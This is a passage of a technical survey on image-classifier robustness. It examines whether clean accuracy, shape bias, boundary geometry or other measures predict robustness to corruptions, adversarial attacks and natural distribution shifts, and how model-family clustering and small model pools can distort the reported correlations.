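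With only 39 models, the analysis could easily have missed a smaller second component. The shared component may also be partly an artefact, because some of the tests use the same videos and because a straight line fits a curved trend badly in the same places on every test. For example, if a shift lowers every model's accuracy by 1 on the logit scale, models with clean accuracies of 60%, 75% and 90% score 35.6%, 52.5% and 76.8%. The middle model is then 3.7 points below a straight line through the other two, although none of the three is unusually robust. Several tests with this curve would produce matching residuals.

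Djolonga and colleagues also checked how well the scores distinguish kinds of model. They trained a simple classifier to predict which of the 12 groups a model came from, first from its ImageNet accuracy alone and then with one or two robustness scores added. Most scores helped very little. The best pair was ObjectNet and YouTube-BB, a set of video frames, although other pairs did about equally well. Someone who can run only two robustness tests should probably choose tests that use new images rather than altered ImageNet images.

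### From altered images to new photographs

Effective robustness is how much better a model does on a harder test than its clean accuracy predicts. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* compares it across tests, using the models in its 204-model testbed that had extra training data or a robustness technique. Effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on the new photographs in ImageNetV2, so it explained about 6% of the variance. For effective robustness to PGD attacks, the correlation with ImageNetV2 was −0.05.

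Measurement noise could partly explain the weak correlation. Effective robustness varied across these models by roughly 20 points on corruptions but only about three on ImageNetV2. If half of the variance on ImageNetV2 were sampling error, the true correlation would be 0.24 / √0.5 = 0.34, which is still weak.

An average over 38 corruptions could also hide a few that predict natural shifts better. Brightness changes and Gaussian blur correlated more strongly with performance on newly collected images than most other corruptions did. Testing on blurred images may therefore help identify robust models, even though training on brightened or blurred images did not make models much more robust to the new images.

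These weak correlations seem to contradict the shared component that Djolonga and colleagues found, but the two pools of models differ. Several of their 39 models had far more training data, which can help on every test. The larger testbed includes many models that use robustness techniques, which often help with corruptions but rarely with new photographs.

Adversarial training helps with some natural shifts, particularly those that resemble an attack. Some video tests count a model's worst answer across neighbouring frames, which is similar to an attack because both use the worst result from many small changes. Of all the synthetic tests in the 204-model study, attacks had the highest correlation with these video tests. Adversarially trained models are well above the trend lines on the video tests, but they are usually no more accurate than ordinary models.

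The benefit was more useful on ImageNet-R, the collection of paintings, toys and other renditions. One network combined PGD training with a design that filters noise out of its internal features. It scored 22.7 points above the trend line and 5.7 points higher than the same network without these changes. AdvProp, which trains on attacked images but keeps separate normalization settings for them, reached 57.8%, the highest accuracy of any model in the testbed without extra training data.

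### Do attacks and corruptions go together?

There is a geometric reason to expect a link between robustness to attacks and robustness to random noise. Suppose the boundary between two labels is flat near an image and lies at a Euclidean distance D from it. An attacker needs a change of length D to reach the boundary. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value crosses it with probability

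Φ(−D / σ)

If noise with σ = 0.1 changes the label 1% of the time, the distance D to the nearest boundary is 0.23. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that noise has a total length of about 39, which is about 170 times the size of the attacker's change. Doubling D would make the model harder to attack and almost eliminate its failures under this noise. The link should be weaker for fog or blur, which make large changes in particular directions, because D is a poor guide to how far away the boundary is in those directions.

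Liu and colleagues built ARES-Bench partly because earlier benchmarks had rarely tested attacks and natural shifts together. They found that, for a given architecture, robustness to attacks correlated positively with robustness to corruptions and to out-of-domain images. Hesse and colleagues got the same result with a similar pool of models, but both correlations disappeared across all 326 of their models. Their out-of-domain score combines ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch with three sets of artificially altered pictures: one repainted in other styles, one reduced to edges and one to silhouettes.

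They blame the disagreement on the small model pools in earlier studies. But a link among models with the same architecture can disappear when a study mixes architectures, so the result from all 326 models doesn't refute the original finding. The similar pool mixed architectures too, so it doesn't directly confirm that finding either.

A larger pool can also be misleading if it contains many unusual models. Hesse and colleagues found that attack robustness correlated negatively with the other two kinds among convolutional networks, but positively among transformers. The negative correlation appeared only in convolutional networks trained on the ordinary ImageNet dataset, not in those trained on the larger ImageNet-21k.

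That group includes all 57 models trained with the A1, A2 and A3 recipes, one per recipe for each of 19 architectures. Compared with ordinary versions of the same networks, the A1 models have far higher robustness ratios under the weak attacks, but their ratios average only 0.06 instead of 0.50 under corruptions and 0.31 instead of 0.52 on out-of-domain images. The 57 models make up 17% of the pool and could cancel out a positive correlation among the rest.

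Hesse and colleagues don't report the correlations without these models. The last two rows below are calculated from their published table of scores and are approximate because that table rounds each score to two decimals.

| Models included | Attacks and corruptions | Attacks and out-of-domain images |
|---|---|---|
| Pool similar to that of Liu and colleagues | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| All 326 models | 0.01 (p = 0.84) | −0.08 (p = 0.15) |
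| Without the 57 A1, A2 and A3 models | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Also without 12 others with very low corruption scores | 0.64 | 0.43 |

Without the 57 models, both correlations are clearly positive. The correlation between attack and corruption robustness among convolutional networks also becomes positive, at about 0.42 across the remaining 113. The last row is weaker evidence because removing models for their low corruption scores could itself change the correlation. The 57 models share a family of training recipes, which is a reason to separate them regardless of their scores.

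### Are the low corruption scores real?

Hesse and colleagues suggest that the newer recipes make the networks overfit to ordinary ImageNet pictures, possibly because of the long training time. But A3 models train for only a sixth as long as A1 models and have an even lower average corruption ratio (0.04 against 0.06).

The scores are also surprisingly low. The A1 version of ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 80% and a corruption ratio of 0.05, so it labels only about 4% of the corrupted images correctly, compared with about 19% for AlexNet in the same study. Five of ImageNet-C's 75 combinations of corruption type and severity change only the brightness. A model that labeled 65% of those images correctly and every other image incorrectly would still average 4.3%. To score about 4%, the A1 network would therefore have to mislabel almost all the corrupted images, including very mildly corrupted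 ones.

Some ordinary models show the same pattern. Three RegNets of increasing size have nearly the same clean accuracy:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Attack score | Corruption ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet-y-3.2gf | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| RegNet-y-4gf | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| RegNet-y-8gf | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.57 |

Size can't plausibly explain why only the middle network fails on corrupted images. Its published weights may come from a different training recipe, or the test software may have prepared its images incorrectly. The software did work correctly for at least the standard ResNet-50, whose ratio of 0.51 matches the original ImageNet-C results.

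These low scores also affect a conclusion about semi-supervised training, which uses both labelled and unlabelled images. Hesse and colleagues report that it lowers the average corruption ratio across 13 pairs of models from 0.58 to 0.45. For the eight EfficientNet pairs, however, the average rises from 0.61 to 0.69. The overall drop comes from the other five pairs, where the average falls from about 0.53 to 0.07.

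An evaluation error is a plausible explanation, but the published scores can't prove it. Rerunning one A1 network on ImageNet-C with independently written software would be a good first check. These models' high attack scores are also doubtful, since most of their advantage disappeared under AutoAttack. The near-zero correlation across all 326 models is therefore poor evidence that attack robustness and corruption robustness are unrelated.

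### Changes that help with one kind and not another

Corruption robustness was much more strongly linked to out-of-domain robustness, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across the 326 models. Clean accuracy explains almost none of this link, as the partial correlation is still 0.79. The suspicious models probably make the link look stronger than it is, because they do badly on both tests. The result is consistent with the 0.24 for ImageNetV2, since edge drawings and repainted pictures are much closer to corruptions than new photographs are.

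The averages Hesse and colleagues report for matched groups show which changes improve several kinds of robustness at once. All scores are robustness ratios, and the attacks are FGSM and PGD.

| Change to the models | Models per group | Attacks | Corruptions | Out-of-domain images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised → self-supervised pretraining, then full fine-tuning | 25 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.58 → 0.73 |
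| Transformers trained on ImageNet → ImageNet-21k | 16 | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.61 → 0.69 |
| Normal → adversarial training | 11 | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.60 → 0.63 |
| Ordinary → image-text models | 24 | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.56 → 1.00 |

Self-supervised pretraining raises all three robustness scores, although its advantage against attacks disappears under AutoAttack. If the models in a pool differed mainly in whether they had this pretraining, each kind of robustness would seem to predict the others. Training transformers on more data makes them more robust to corruptions and out-of-domain images but easier to attack, so a pool that varied mainly in the amount of training data could show a negative correlation between attack and corruption robustness.

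Adversarial training more than quadruples the attack score, but the changes in the other two ratios are small and not statistically significant. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, so the share of corrupted images labeled correctly falls from about 54% to 46%. The image-text models are much more robust on out-of-domain images but no more robust to corruptions, so even the strong link between those two kinds of robustness does not hold for some models. A developer choosing between an ordinary transformer and an image-text model for sketches would learn little from testing them on blurred photographs.

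## Do other properties predict robustness better than clean accuracy?

Two classifiers with the same clean accuracy can differ a lot on noisy pictures, on drawings or under adversarial attack. Researchers have looked for other properties of a trained network that predict the difference, such as how much it relies on shapes or how far its decision boundaries lie from the images. Many of these properties correlate with robustness in some group of models. But to be useful, a property has to improve on predictions made from clean accuracy alone, and it has to do so for models outside the group where researchers found the correlation.

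Partial correlation tests whether a property adds anything. If r_PR is the correlation between the property and robustness, r_PC the correlation between the property and clean accuracy, and r_CR the correlation between clean accuracy and robustness, then

partial correlation = (r_PR − r_PC · r_CR) / √((1 − r_PC²)(1 − r_CR²))

Suppose clean accuracy has a correlation of 0.85 with robustness. A second property that has correlations of 0.6 with robustness and 0.7 with clean accuracy adds almost nothing to a prediction based on clean accuracy, because its partial correlation with robustness, controlling for clean accuracy, is only 0.01. If the property instead has a correlation of only 0.4 with robustness but none with clean accuracy, its partial correlation is 0.76, and adding it would raise the explained variance in robustness from 72% to 88%.

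A predictor that takes more computation than the robustness test it replaces has little practical use, although it may still help researchers understand why some models are robust.

### Shapes and frequencies

People recognise objects mainly by shape, while networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture. Researchers measure this with pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a bear with the surface of a clock, and count which of the two classes the model names:

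shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People score about 0.96 and an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 0.21. The formula ignores pictures for which the model predicts neither the shape's class nor the texture's. A network that predicts the shape's class for 30 pictures out of 1,000, the texture's class for 10 and some other class for the remaining 960 would score 0.75.

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested whether shape bias and several related properties predict performance. Their 48 main models are all ResNet-50s trained without outside data, so neither architecture nor extra images can explain the differences between them. The models are one baseline, 15 networks adversarially trained at increasing strengths, 12 trained with data augmentation, 10 with newer training recipes, six with self-supervised pretraining,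 three trained on stylized pictures and one with frozen random filters. Gavrikov and Keuper ran every test themselves on the same machine with the same image preparation, because published scores often come from incompatible set-ups.

Besides shape bias, they measured how much of its accuracy each network keeps when a filter removes some of an image's spatial frequencies. Low frequencies carry the broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry fine texture and edges. The score is accuracy on the filtered images divided by clean accuracy, averaged over four filter strengths.

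The last property was the critical band, the range of frequencies in which added noise most disrupts recognition. To find it, the researchers added noise of different strengths and frequencies to grey, low-contrast images and recorded where accuracy fell below a threshold. They then fitted a bell curve to the result to get the band's width, centre and peak sensitivity. The band is one octave wide in people (its highest frequency is twice its lowest) and considerably wider in networks.

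| Property | Clean images and ImageNetV2 | Corruptions and ImageNet-A | Renditions, sketches, stylized pictures | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape bias | Strongly negative | No common trend | Moderately positive without adversarial training | Best near 0.5 with adversarial training |
| Low-frequency score | None overall | None overall | None overall | Positive |
| High-frequency score | Positive | Positive | Positive | Negative |
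| Width of critical band | Narrower is better | Narrower is better | Weak | Wider is better |
| Centre of critical band | None | None | None | None |

No property predicted all four kinds of performance. Six properties, four groups of tests and three sets of models (all 48, those with adversarial training and those without) gave 72 correlations. Three or four of these would pass the usual significance test by chance even if none were real, so an isolated weak correlation means little.

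Individual networks show how little shape bias reveals about corruptions:

| Training | Shape bias | Clean (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | PGD, 0.5/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.21 | 76.2 | 41.1 | 24.1 | 18.4 |
| PixMix (blends in fractal-like patterns) | 0.23 | 77.4 | 51.9 | 28.6 | 22.3 |
| Noisy images | 0.51 | 67.2 | 44.4 | 20.0 | 48.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 0.52 | 75.8 | 59.5 | 32.6 | 40.4 |
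| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 0.54 | 69.1 | 37.5 | 23.1 | 65.3 |
| Stylized pictures only | 0.81 | 60.2 | 39.8 | 30.1 | 12.3 |

Three of these networks have a shape bias between 0.51 and 0.54, but their accuracies on ImageNet-C differ by up to 22 points. PixMix is almost 11 points more accurate than the baseline on ImageNet-C, with nearly the same shape bias. The attack scores come from PGD with a step of 2/255 and a budget of 0.5/255, so every step pushes each pixel to the edge of its allowed range. An attack with smaller steps might find more mistakes.

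The correlation between shape bias and accuracy on renditions, sketches and stylized pictures is partly circular. Stylized pictures keep an object's shape and replace its texture, so they test much the same thing as shape bias. The network trained only on stylized pictures gets 91% of them right, which raises its average over the three test sets to 54%, compared with 46% for the network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. The latter does better on renditions and sketches.

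An experiment that deliberately changes shape bias is stronger evidence than any of these correlations. Gavrikov and Keuper cite one from 2021, in which Mummadi and colleagues developed an augmentation method that raised shape bias without improving robustness to common corruptions. A higher shape bias is therefore not enough to make a network robust to these corruptions, although it may still help with drawings, which lack the usual textures.

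The low-frequency score shows how a correlation across all 48 models can be close to zero when trends within groups run in opposite directions. The score rose from 0.62 to 0.78 between the weakest and strongest adversarial training, while accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 40.9% to 28.8%. The score also rose from 0.63 to 0.84 between the baseline and DeepAugment and AugMix, but there ImageNet-C accuracy rose by 18 points. A developer would therefore need to know how each network was trained to interpret its score.

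The high-frequency score looks more promising. The three networks with the highest scores are also the three most accurate on ImageNet-C: PRIME, another augmentation method (0.13), DeepAugment with AugMix (0.09) and DeepAugment alone (0.06). None of them reaches 77% accuracy on clean images, while all ten networks with newer recipes exceed it, so the score does provide information that clean accuracy doesn't. But NoisyMix comes a close fourth on ImageNet-C with a score of 0.01, the same as the baseline's. All four networks trained on deliberately distorted images, so anyone who knew their training recipes could have guessed that they would do well on corruptions.

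The critical band is hard to measure reliably. The baseline's fitted width was more than 11,000 before correcting for how much low contrast itself hurts a network, and 5.67 after. Even with the correction, at least ten networks had exactly the same width, although their accuracies on ImageNet-C ranged from 38% to 55%. Most networks also had the highest possible peak sensitivity, so that score barely distinguishes them.

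Clean accuracy did better than this in the same pool. Its rank correlation with the other test sets averaged 0.79, excluding the stylized pictures and the attack, which it did not predict. The only predictor that did slightly better was accuracy on ImageNet-C̄, which has ten further corruptions, at 0.83. ImageNet-C̄ is itself a robustness test, so using it still means running one, but it takes less compute than ImageNet-C because it has fewer corruption types.

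### Different winners for different shifts

In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) looked for properties that explain why some models lie above the usual trend line. Several of their measures track a model's predictions as one image gradually turns into another. The simplest version blends the pixels of two images. Another splits each image into amplitudes and phases and changes only one of the two. The amplitudes give the strength of each frequency, and the phases hold most of the information about edges and structure. The measures record how erratically the predictions change over 100 steps, or the step at which the label first changes. The researchers also measured the size of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how strongly the outputs react to small changes in the pixels.

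They tested these measures on CIFAR-10 networks with 50% to 95% of their weights removed. Ordinary pruning removes weights from a trained network. "Rewinding" methods also reset the remaining weights to earlier values and train them again. "Initialization" methods search the random starting weights for a good smaller network. The table gives r² for accuracy on pixelated images, averaged over three architectures.

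| Predictor | Ordinary pruning | Rewinding | Initialization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Size of the Jacobian | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Pixel blending within a class | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Jumps when amplitudes change | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Jumps when phases change | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.61 |

The best predictor differs in each column, even though the corruption is the same. The Jacobian explains three quarters of the variance for one way of pruning and almost none for the other two. For changes in brightness, clean accuracy was the best predictor in all three columns, with r² between 0.89 and 0.97. These groups of networks are small, so some of the differences between columns may be due to chance, but a researcher who had tested only the rewinding methods could easily have concluded that the Jacobian predicts robustness best.

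The new frequency measures predicted robustness much better than clean accuracy did in one group of 33 ImageNet models. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues made these models by averaging the weights of CLIP networks before and after fine-tuning, in different proportions. The result may not extend to other models, because all 33 come from just three CLIP networks. Across all the models and distribution shifts in the study, no measure, including clean accuracy, was consistently the best.

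The computation is also substantial. With 7,000 paths of 100 images each, one ImageNet model has to process 700,000 images, compared with 90,000 for testing it directly on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

### Decision boundaries and flat losses

Another group of predictors describes the geometry of a network. These could plausibly predict robustness, since an attack succeeds by pushing an image across a decision boundary.

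| Property | What it measures | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|
| Probability margin | Probability of the right class minus that of the strongest rival | One run of the model |
| Distance margin | Distance from the image to the nearest boundary | Exact value impractical; an estimate takes an attack |
| Boundary thickness | Length of the stretch over which the model changes its mind | An attack, plus runs along a line |
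| Local Lipschitz constant | Largest change in output relative to the change in the image, near that image | Exact value often impractical; an estimate takes an attack |
| Flatness of the loss | How little the loss rises when the weights change slightly | From one extra gradient step to many attacks |

Even the estimates can take a lot of computation for large models, as *Complexity Matters* (2024) notes for the local Lipschitz constant. Computing one version of flatness involves altering the weights at random ten times and attacking every image again each time. Including the attack on the unaltered network, that makes eleven attacks per image, while a single attack on each test image would already give the adversarial accuracy.

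Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, proposed boundary thickness as an improvement on the margin. They attack an image x until the model gives it another label, and call the result x*. Then they move in a straight line from x to x* and track g, the probability of the first label minus that of the second:

thickness = average of ‖x − x*‖ × (share of the line on which 0 < g < 0.75)

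On CIFAR-10, networks trained with mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, had thicker boundaries than ordinarily trained ones and were more accurate on corrupted images. Networks trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had thinner boundaries and were less accurate on corrupted images. Yang, Khanna and colleagues then added random noise to mixup to thicken the boundary further. This lowered clean accuracy from 96.0% to 94.4%, but raised accuracy on corrupted images from 78.5% to 83.6% and accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 2.0% to 11.7%. In this comparison, boundary thickness predicted robustness better than clean accuracy did.

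However, thickness depends on a model's confidence as well as on where its boundary lies. For a linear classifier with two classes and weights w, it equals

ln 7 / ‖w‖ ≈ 1.95 / ‖w‖

provided the line covers the whole range of g. Doubling all the weights and the constant term halves the thickness but doesn't move the boundary. A difference in thickness between two models can therefore come from how training sets their confidence, with no difference in how easy they are to fool. *Position* (2025) raises a related concern about measures of this kind. Modest changes in training barely affect how well a network does on new images, so a measure that reacts strongly to such changes is probably tracking something else.

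### How an average can hide a reversal

Yang, Khanna and colleagues compared a fairly small number of networks. The standard method for larger comparisons comes from *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, by Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019). They trained more than 10,000 networks and tested about 40 measures as predictors of the generalization gap rather than of robustness. The generalization gap is how much better a network does on its training images than on new images of the same kind.

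They varied seven training settings with three options each, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. Repeated runs and a second dataset make up the rest of the 10,000. To judge a measure, they took groups of three networks that differed in only one setting, such as the dropout rate, and computed Kendall's tau between the measure and the gap within each group. They averaged tau over each setting's groups, then over the seven settings. This matters because a measure that reflected only a network's depth, and was otherwise random, would have a tau of 0.36 over the whole pool but an average of only 0.11 over the seven settings.

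But even a careful average can mislead. One of their better measures was sharpness, the opposite of flatness, which should be higher for networks with a larger gap:

| Setting that varies | Average tau between sharpness and the gap |
|---|---|
| Network depth | 0.82 |
| Learning rate | 0.72 |
| Weight decay | 0.59 |
| Batch size | 0.54 |
| Optimizer | 0.30 |
| Network width | 0.19 |
| Dropout rate | −0.36 |
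| Average | 0.40 |

A tau of 0.40 means that sharpness puts about 70% of pairs in the right order. The average doesn't show that this falls to 32% when only the dropout rate varies. A developer would therefore do better choosing a dropout rate at random than using sharpness to choose it.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) judged 24 measures by their worst result over many combinations of data and training settings. None was reliable by this standard, although some worked in 90% of the cases on one of the two datasets. The standard is strict, and someone who knows that only the learning rate will vary could reasonably use sharpness. But when a company compares models from different developers, many settings differ at once and some are unknown, so there is a real risk that a measure will unexpectedly rank the worse model higher.

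### A test on 1,344 networks

In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to adversarial robustness. They trained 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks, varying the architecture, training method, number of attack steps in training, optimizer, batch size, data augmentation, extra data and early stopping. The training methods were ordinary training, standard adversarial training and two of its variants, TRADES and MART.

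Their main target was the gap between adversarial accuracy on the training images and on the test images, rather than adversarial accuracy itself. A small gap doesn't make a model robust. An ordinary network that fails on every attacked training and test image has a gap of zero, while a far more robust network that resists 100% of attacks on training images and 55% on test images has a gap of 45 points.

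Kim and colleagues computed every measure on the training images. An appendix repeats the analysis for adversarial accuracy itself. The table compares the two over the whole pool.

| Measure | Tau with the gap | Tau with adversarial accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Probability margin on attacked images | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Loss on attacked images | −0.78 | −0.58 |
| Size of the loss gradient with respect to the image | −0.42 | −0.17 |
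| Sharpness, averaged over random weight changes | −0.36 | −0.42 |
| Local Lipschitz constant | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Boundary thickness | −0.02 | 0.32 |
| Number of parameters | −0.03 | 0.02 |

The margin on attacked training images is the best predictor in both columns. A larger margin goes with higher adversarial accuracy on new images, but also with a larger gap, which is a worse result. The margin is itself close to being a robustness test, because computing it takes the same attack and it is positive exactly when the model still classifies the attacked training image correctly.

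Kim and colleagues also checked their results by holding one training setting fixed while all the others varied, and by comparing only networks with a similar loss on attacked images. The size of the image gradient held up best among networks with a similar loss, with a tau of −0.35 with the gap. Networks with larger gradients had smaller gaps, probably because a network that has memorised its training images is very confident about them, which shrinks both the loss and its gradient. The margin, the loss and the image gradient also correlated with the gap among more than 100 RobustBench models that Kim and colleagues had not trained. This is one of the few checks on outside models in this literature.

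The image gradient helps predict the gap but is little help in predicting adversarial accuracy. Among the networks with a low loss on attacked training images, a regression on that loss and the image gradient explained 91% of the variance in the gap but only 9% of the variance in adversarial accuracy on test images. With the best of the other measures, the regression explained 48% of the variance in adversarial accuracy.

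Boundary thickness had almost no correlation with the gap over the whole pool, but it predicted the gap well in two subsets. One was the networks trained with standard adversarial training, the method Yang, Khanna and colleagues used in their adversarial experiments. The other was the networks with a low loss on attacked training images, whatever their training method, where its tau with the gap was −0.50. For flatness, *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) had reported that flatter networks are more robust and have smaller gaps. Kim and colleagues also found that sharper networks had lower adversarial accuracy (tau of −0.42), but in their results sharper networks had smaller gaps, which contradicts the 2021 paper's second claim.

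Kim and colleagues measured robustness with a ten-step PGD attack because running AutoAttack on all their networks would have taken at least a year on six graphics processors. On 30 RobustBench models, the gaps under the two attacks were almost linearly related, with two exceptions. They did not include clean test accuracy among their measures, so their study can show which geometric measures work but not whether any improves on clean accuracy.

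### Using unlabelled images from the new setting

All the predictors so far use only the original images or altered versions of them. A hospital or a car maker often has many images from the place where it will use the model, but no labels for them. It can still check how often two models give the same answer on these images.

The agreement line that Baek and colleagues found nearly coincides with the accuracy line. This makes it possible to estimate the accuracy line without labels from the new setting. Suppose one pair of models agrees on 80% of the clean images and 65% of the new ones, and another pair agrees on 90% and 78%. On the probit scale, the line through these two points is

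Φ⁻¹(shifted rate) = 0.88 · Φ⁻¹(clean rate) − 0.35

For a model with 85% clean accuracy, this line predicts about 71% accuracy on the new images. A real estimate would use many pairs.

A developer can use the prediction to estimate how much accuracy to expect, which clean accuracy alone can't show. It doesn't help in choosing between models, because a rising line ranks them in the same order as clean accuracy does. If the agreement rates don't fall on a line, the accuracies probably don't either, so ranking the models by clean accuracy is risky. Agreement rates that do fall on a line are weaker evidence that the accuracies do too, because models that rely on the same misleading feature can make the same wrong predictions.

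A developer can also examine a single model's embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers that a network turns an image into before it picks a label. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how far embeddings move when someone compresses, blurs or brightens a picture. They tested six models on nine such changes, each at five strengths. Four of the models are from the CLIP family and two are from DINOv2, a family that Meta trained on unlabelled images. Their main score is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all versions of an image. It is 0 if the embedding never moves and at most 1.

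Within one model, average accuracy on the altered versions of an image fell roughly linearly as the image's radius grew. A regression fitted to half of the images predicted accuracy on the other half with small errors, so the radius could help a developer decide which images to send to a person for checking.

The study doesn't show that the radius can rank models. Liu, Jiang and colleagues measured classification accuracy on ImageNet for only one CLIP model and one DINOv2 model, which is too few to test for a correlation. The radius also didn't perfectly predict which alteration would reduce accuracy most. Defocus blur moved the CLIP model's embeddings most and lowered its accuracy by 8.3 points, but glass blur lowered it by 9.4.

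Embedding stability may also be a poor way to compare the robustness of different models, because classification depends on how far an embedding moves relative to the distance between classes. Suppose one model's classes are 0.2 apart and its embeddings move by 0.1, while another's classes are 1.0 apart and its embeddings move by 0.3. The first model's embeddings are more stable, but it is probably less robust, because they move half the distance to another class, compared with less than a third for the second model.

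The number of parameters is the easiest predictor to obtain, since developers usually publish it. It had almost no rank correlation with adversarial accuracy among the 1,344 networks in Kim and colleagues' study, though these used only three architectures. Whether larger models have more stable embeddings depends on the model family. The larger DINOv2 model was more stable than the smaller one under all nine changes, while larger CLIP models were generally less stable than smaller ones.

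## How can the choice of models mislead?

The usual significance test for a correlation assumes that researchers drew their models independently from a larger population. Hardly any researchers do this. Most download published models, which include several sizes of the same network, models that their developers released because of a good score, and models from years when many aspects of training were changing at once. Any of these can make a correlation misleading, even if every accuracy in the study is measured correctly.

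### Related models

Hesse and colleagues computed their correlations over 326 models. If the models are independent, two unrelated scores have a correlation beyond ±0.11 only 5% of the time, so a correlation of 0.11 counts as significant.

But a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101 share a design and often a training recipe, so the second one tells researchers little that the first one didn't. The design effect measures how much information a pool loses in this way:

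design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ₁ · ρ₂

Here m is the number of models per family, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the correlations between members of the same family on the two scores. The formula multiplies the correlations because having several models from one family is a problem only if they resemble each other on both scores. If they had similar clean accuracies but unrelated robustness, each would still add new information about the link between accuracy and robustness.

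If the 326 models came from 30 equal families of about 11, with a within-family correlation of 0.9 on both scores, the design effect would be 1 + 9.9 × 0.81, or about 9. The models would then carry as much information as about 36 independent ones, and the smallest significant correlation would rise from 0.11 to about 0.33. The correlation of 0.44 between clean accuracy and attack robustness would still be significant, but a correlation of 0.2 would not. The number of families and the 0.9 are assumptions, and a real study would have to estimate them.

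Economists face the same problem when they study workers from one industry or households from one village. Cameron and Miller (2015) warn in *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* that default standard errors can greatly overstate precision when observations come in such clusters.

One remedy is to resample by family. From a pool of 30 families, researchers draw 30 at random, allowing repeats, and keep all the members of each. They compute the correlation, repeat the procedure 10,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If one family is responsible for the correlation, the result will change a lot depending on whether the draw includes it, so the range will be wide.

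Cameron and Miller (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, note that standard methods for clustered data produce intervals that are too narrow when there are only a few clusters, which here are model families. A study of six architectures in 20 sizes each has this problem, because its 120 models come from only six families.

Hesse and colleagues also combine their nine properties into one overall ranking, which depends on the averages and spreads in the pool. To check the ranking, they recomputed those averages and spreads five times, each time from 100 randomly chosen models, and got nearly the same order (an average rank correlation of 0.97). So the choice of those 100 models hardly affects the ranking. But each random sample contains roughly the same mix of families as the full pool, so the check doesn't test how a different mix would affect the ranking.

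Some comparisons count the same model several times. In one comparison of 13 supervised models with 13 self-supervised ones, a ViT-B/16 and a DeiT-S each appear four times on the supervised side, because each has several self-supervised counterparts. Repeating them is reasonable for computing a fair average, but a significance test that treats the 13 entries as independent will overstate the significance of any difference.

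The results of Dünkel and colleagues show how much a correlation can depend on one model family. Their study includes 16 supervised models trained only on ImageNet. The correlations below, calculated from their published scores, compare ImageNet accuracy with accuracy under the strongest generated snow, fog, painting styles and other changes.

| Models | Number | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16 | 0.76 |
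| ConvNeXt and DeiT3 | 9 | 0.91 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.05 |

Among the ResNets, clean accuracy rises from 71.5% to 81.7%, but accuracy under the strongest changes stays between 72% and 75%, so a developer comparing ResNets would learn almost nothing from the 0.76.

Related models can also share a measurement error. All five of these ResNets use the A1 recipe, and A1 networks scored suspiciously low on corrupted images in the study by Hesse and colleagues, where the A1 ResNet-50 labelled only about 4% correctly. Here an A1 ResNet-50 gets 72% even at the strongest setting. The two tests use different changes and different numbers of classes, but a network that does this well on heavy generated snow and fog is unlikely to fail on nearly every slightly blurred photograph. This strengthens the suspicion that something went wrong in the earlier test. Such an error affects every model with the same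 recipe, so adding more of them makes the wrong correlation look more certain.

### Small pools

The pool of 18 ImageNet models that Su and colleagues attacked is typical of the older studies. To find the uncertainty of a correlation r from n independent models, researchers first convert it to

z = ½ · ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

then add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), and convert both results back. For r = 0.5 and n = 18, z is 0.55 ± 0.51, which gives a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.78. The true link could be almost absent or strong enough to be useful. Narrowing the interval to about ±0.1 would take some 220 independent models.

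Differences between two correlations are even less certain. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a test of how well language models forecast simulated worlds, compares its scores with those from two other forecasting benchmarks on the same 14 models. The correlations are 0.85 and 0.46, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.03 to 0.79, so the gap could be close to zero.

A small pool of models can also make an effect appear to go in the wrong direction. Hesse and colleagues retested an earlier finding that adversarial training improves calibration, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. They found the same improvement with the earlier study's three pairs of ImageNet networks, but across their own 11 pairs, calibration got slightly worse on average. The evidence for this reversal is also weak, with a p-value between 0.1 and 0.2.

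### Narrow pools

A correlation depends on how different the models are from one another, not only on how well one score predicts the other. If the scatter around the trend line stays the same while the spread of clean accuracy shrinks to a fraction k of what it was, the correlation changes from r to

r′ = r · k / √(1 − r² + r² · k²)

With r = 0.9 and k = 1/4, r′ is about 0.46. This effect is called range restriction.

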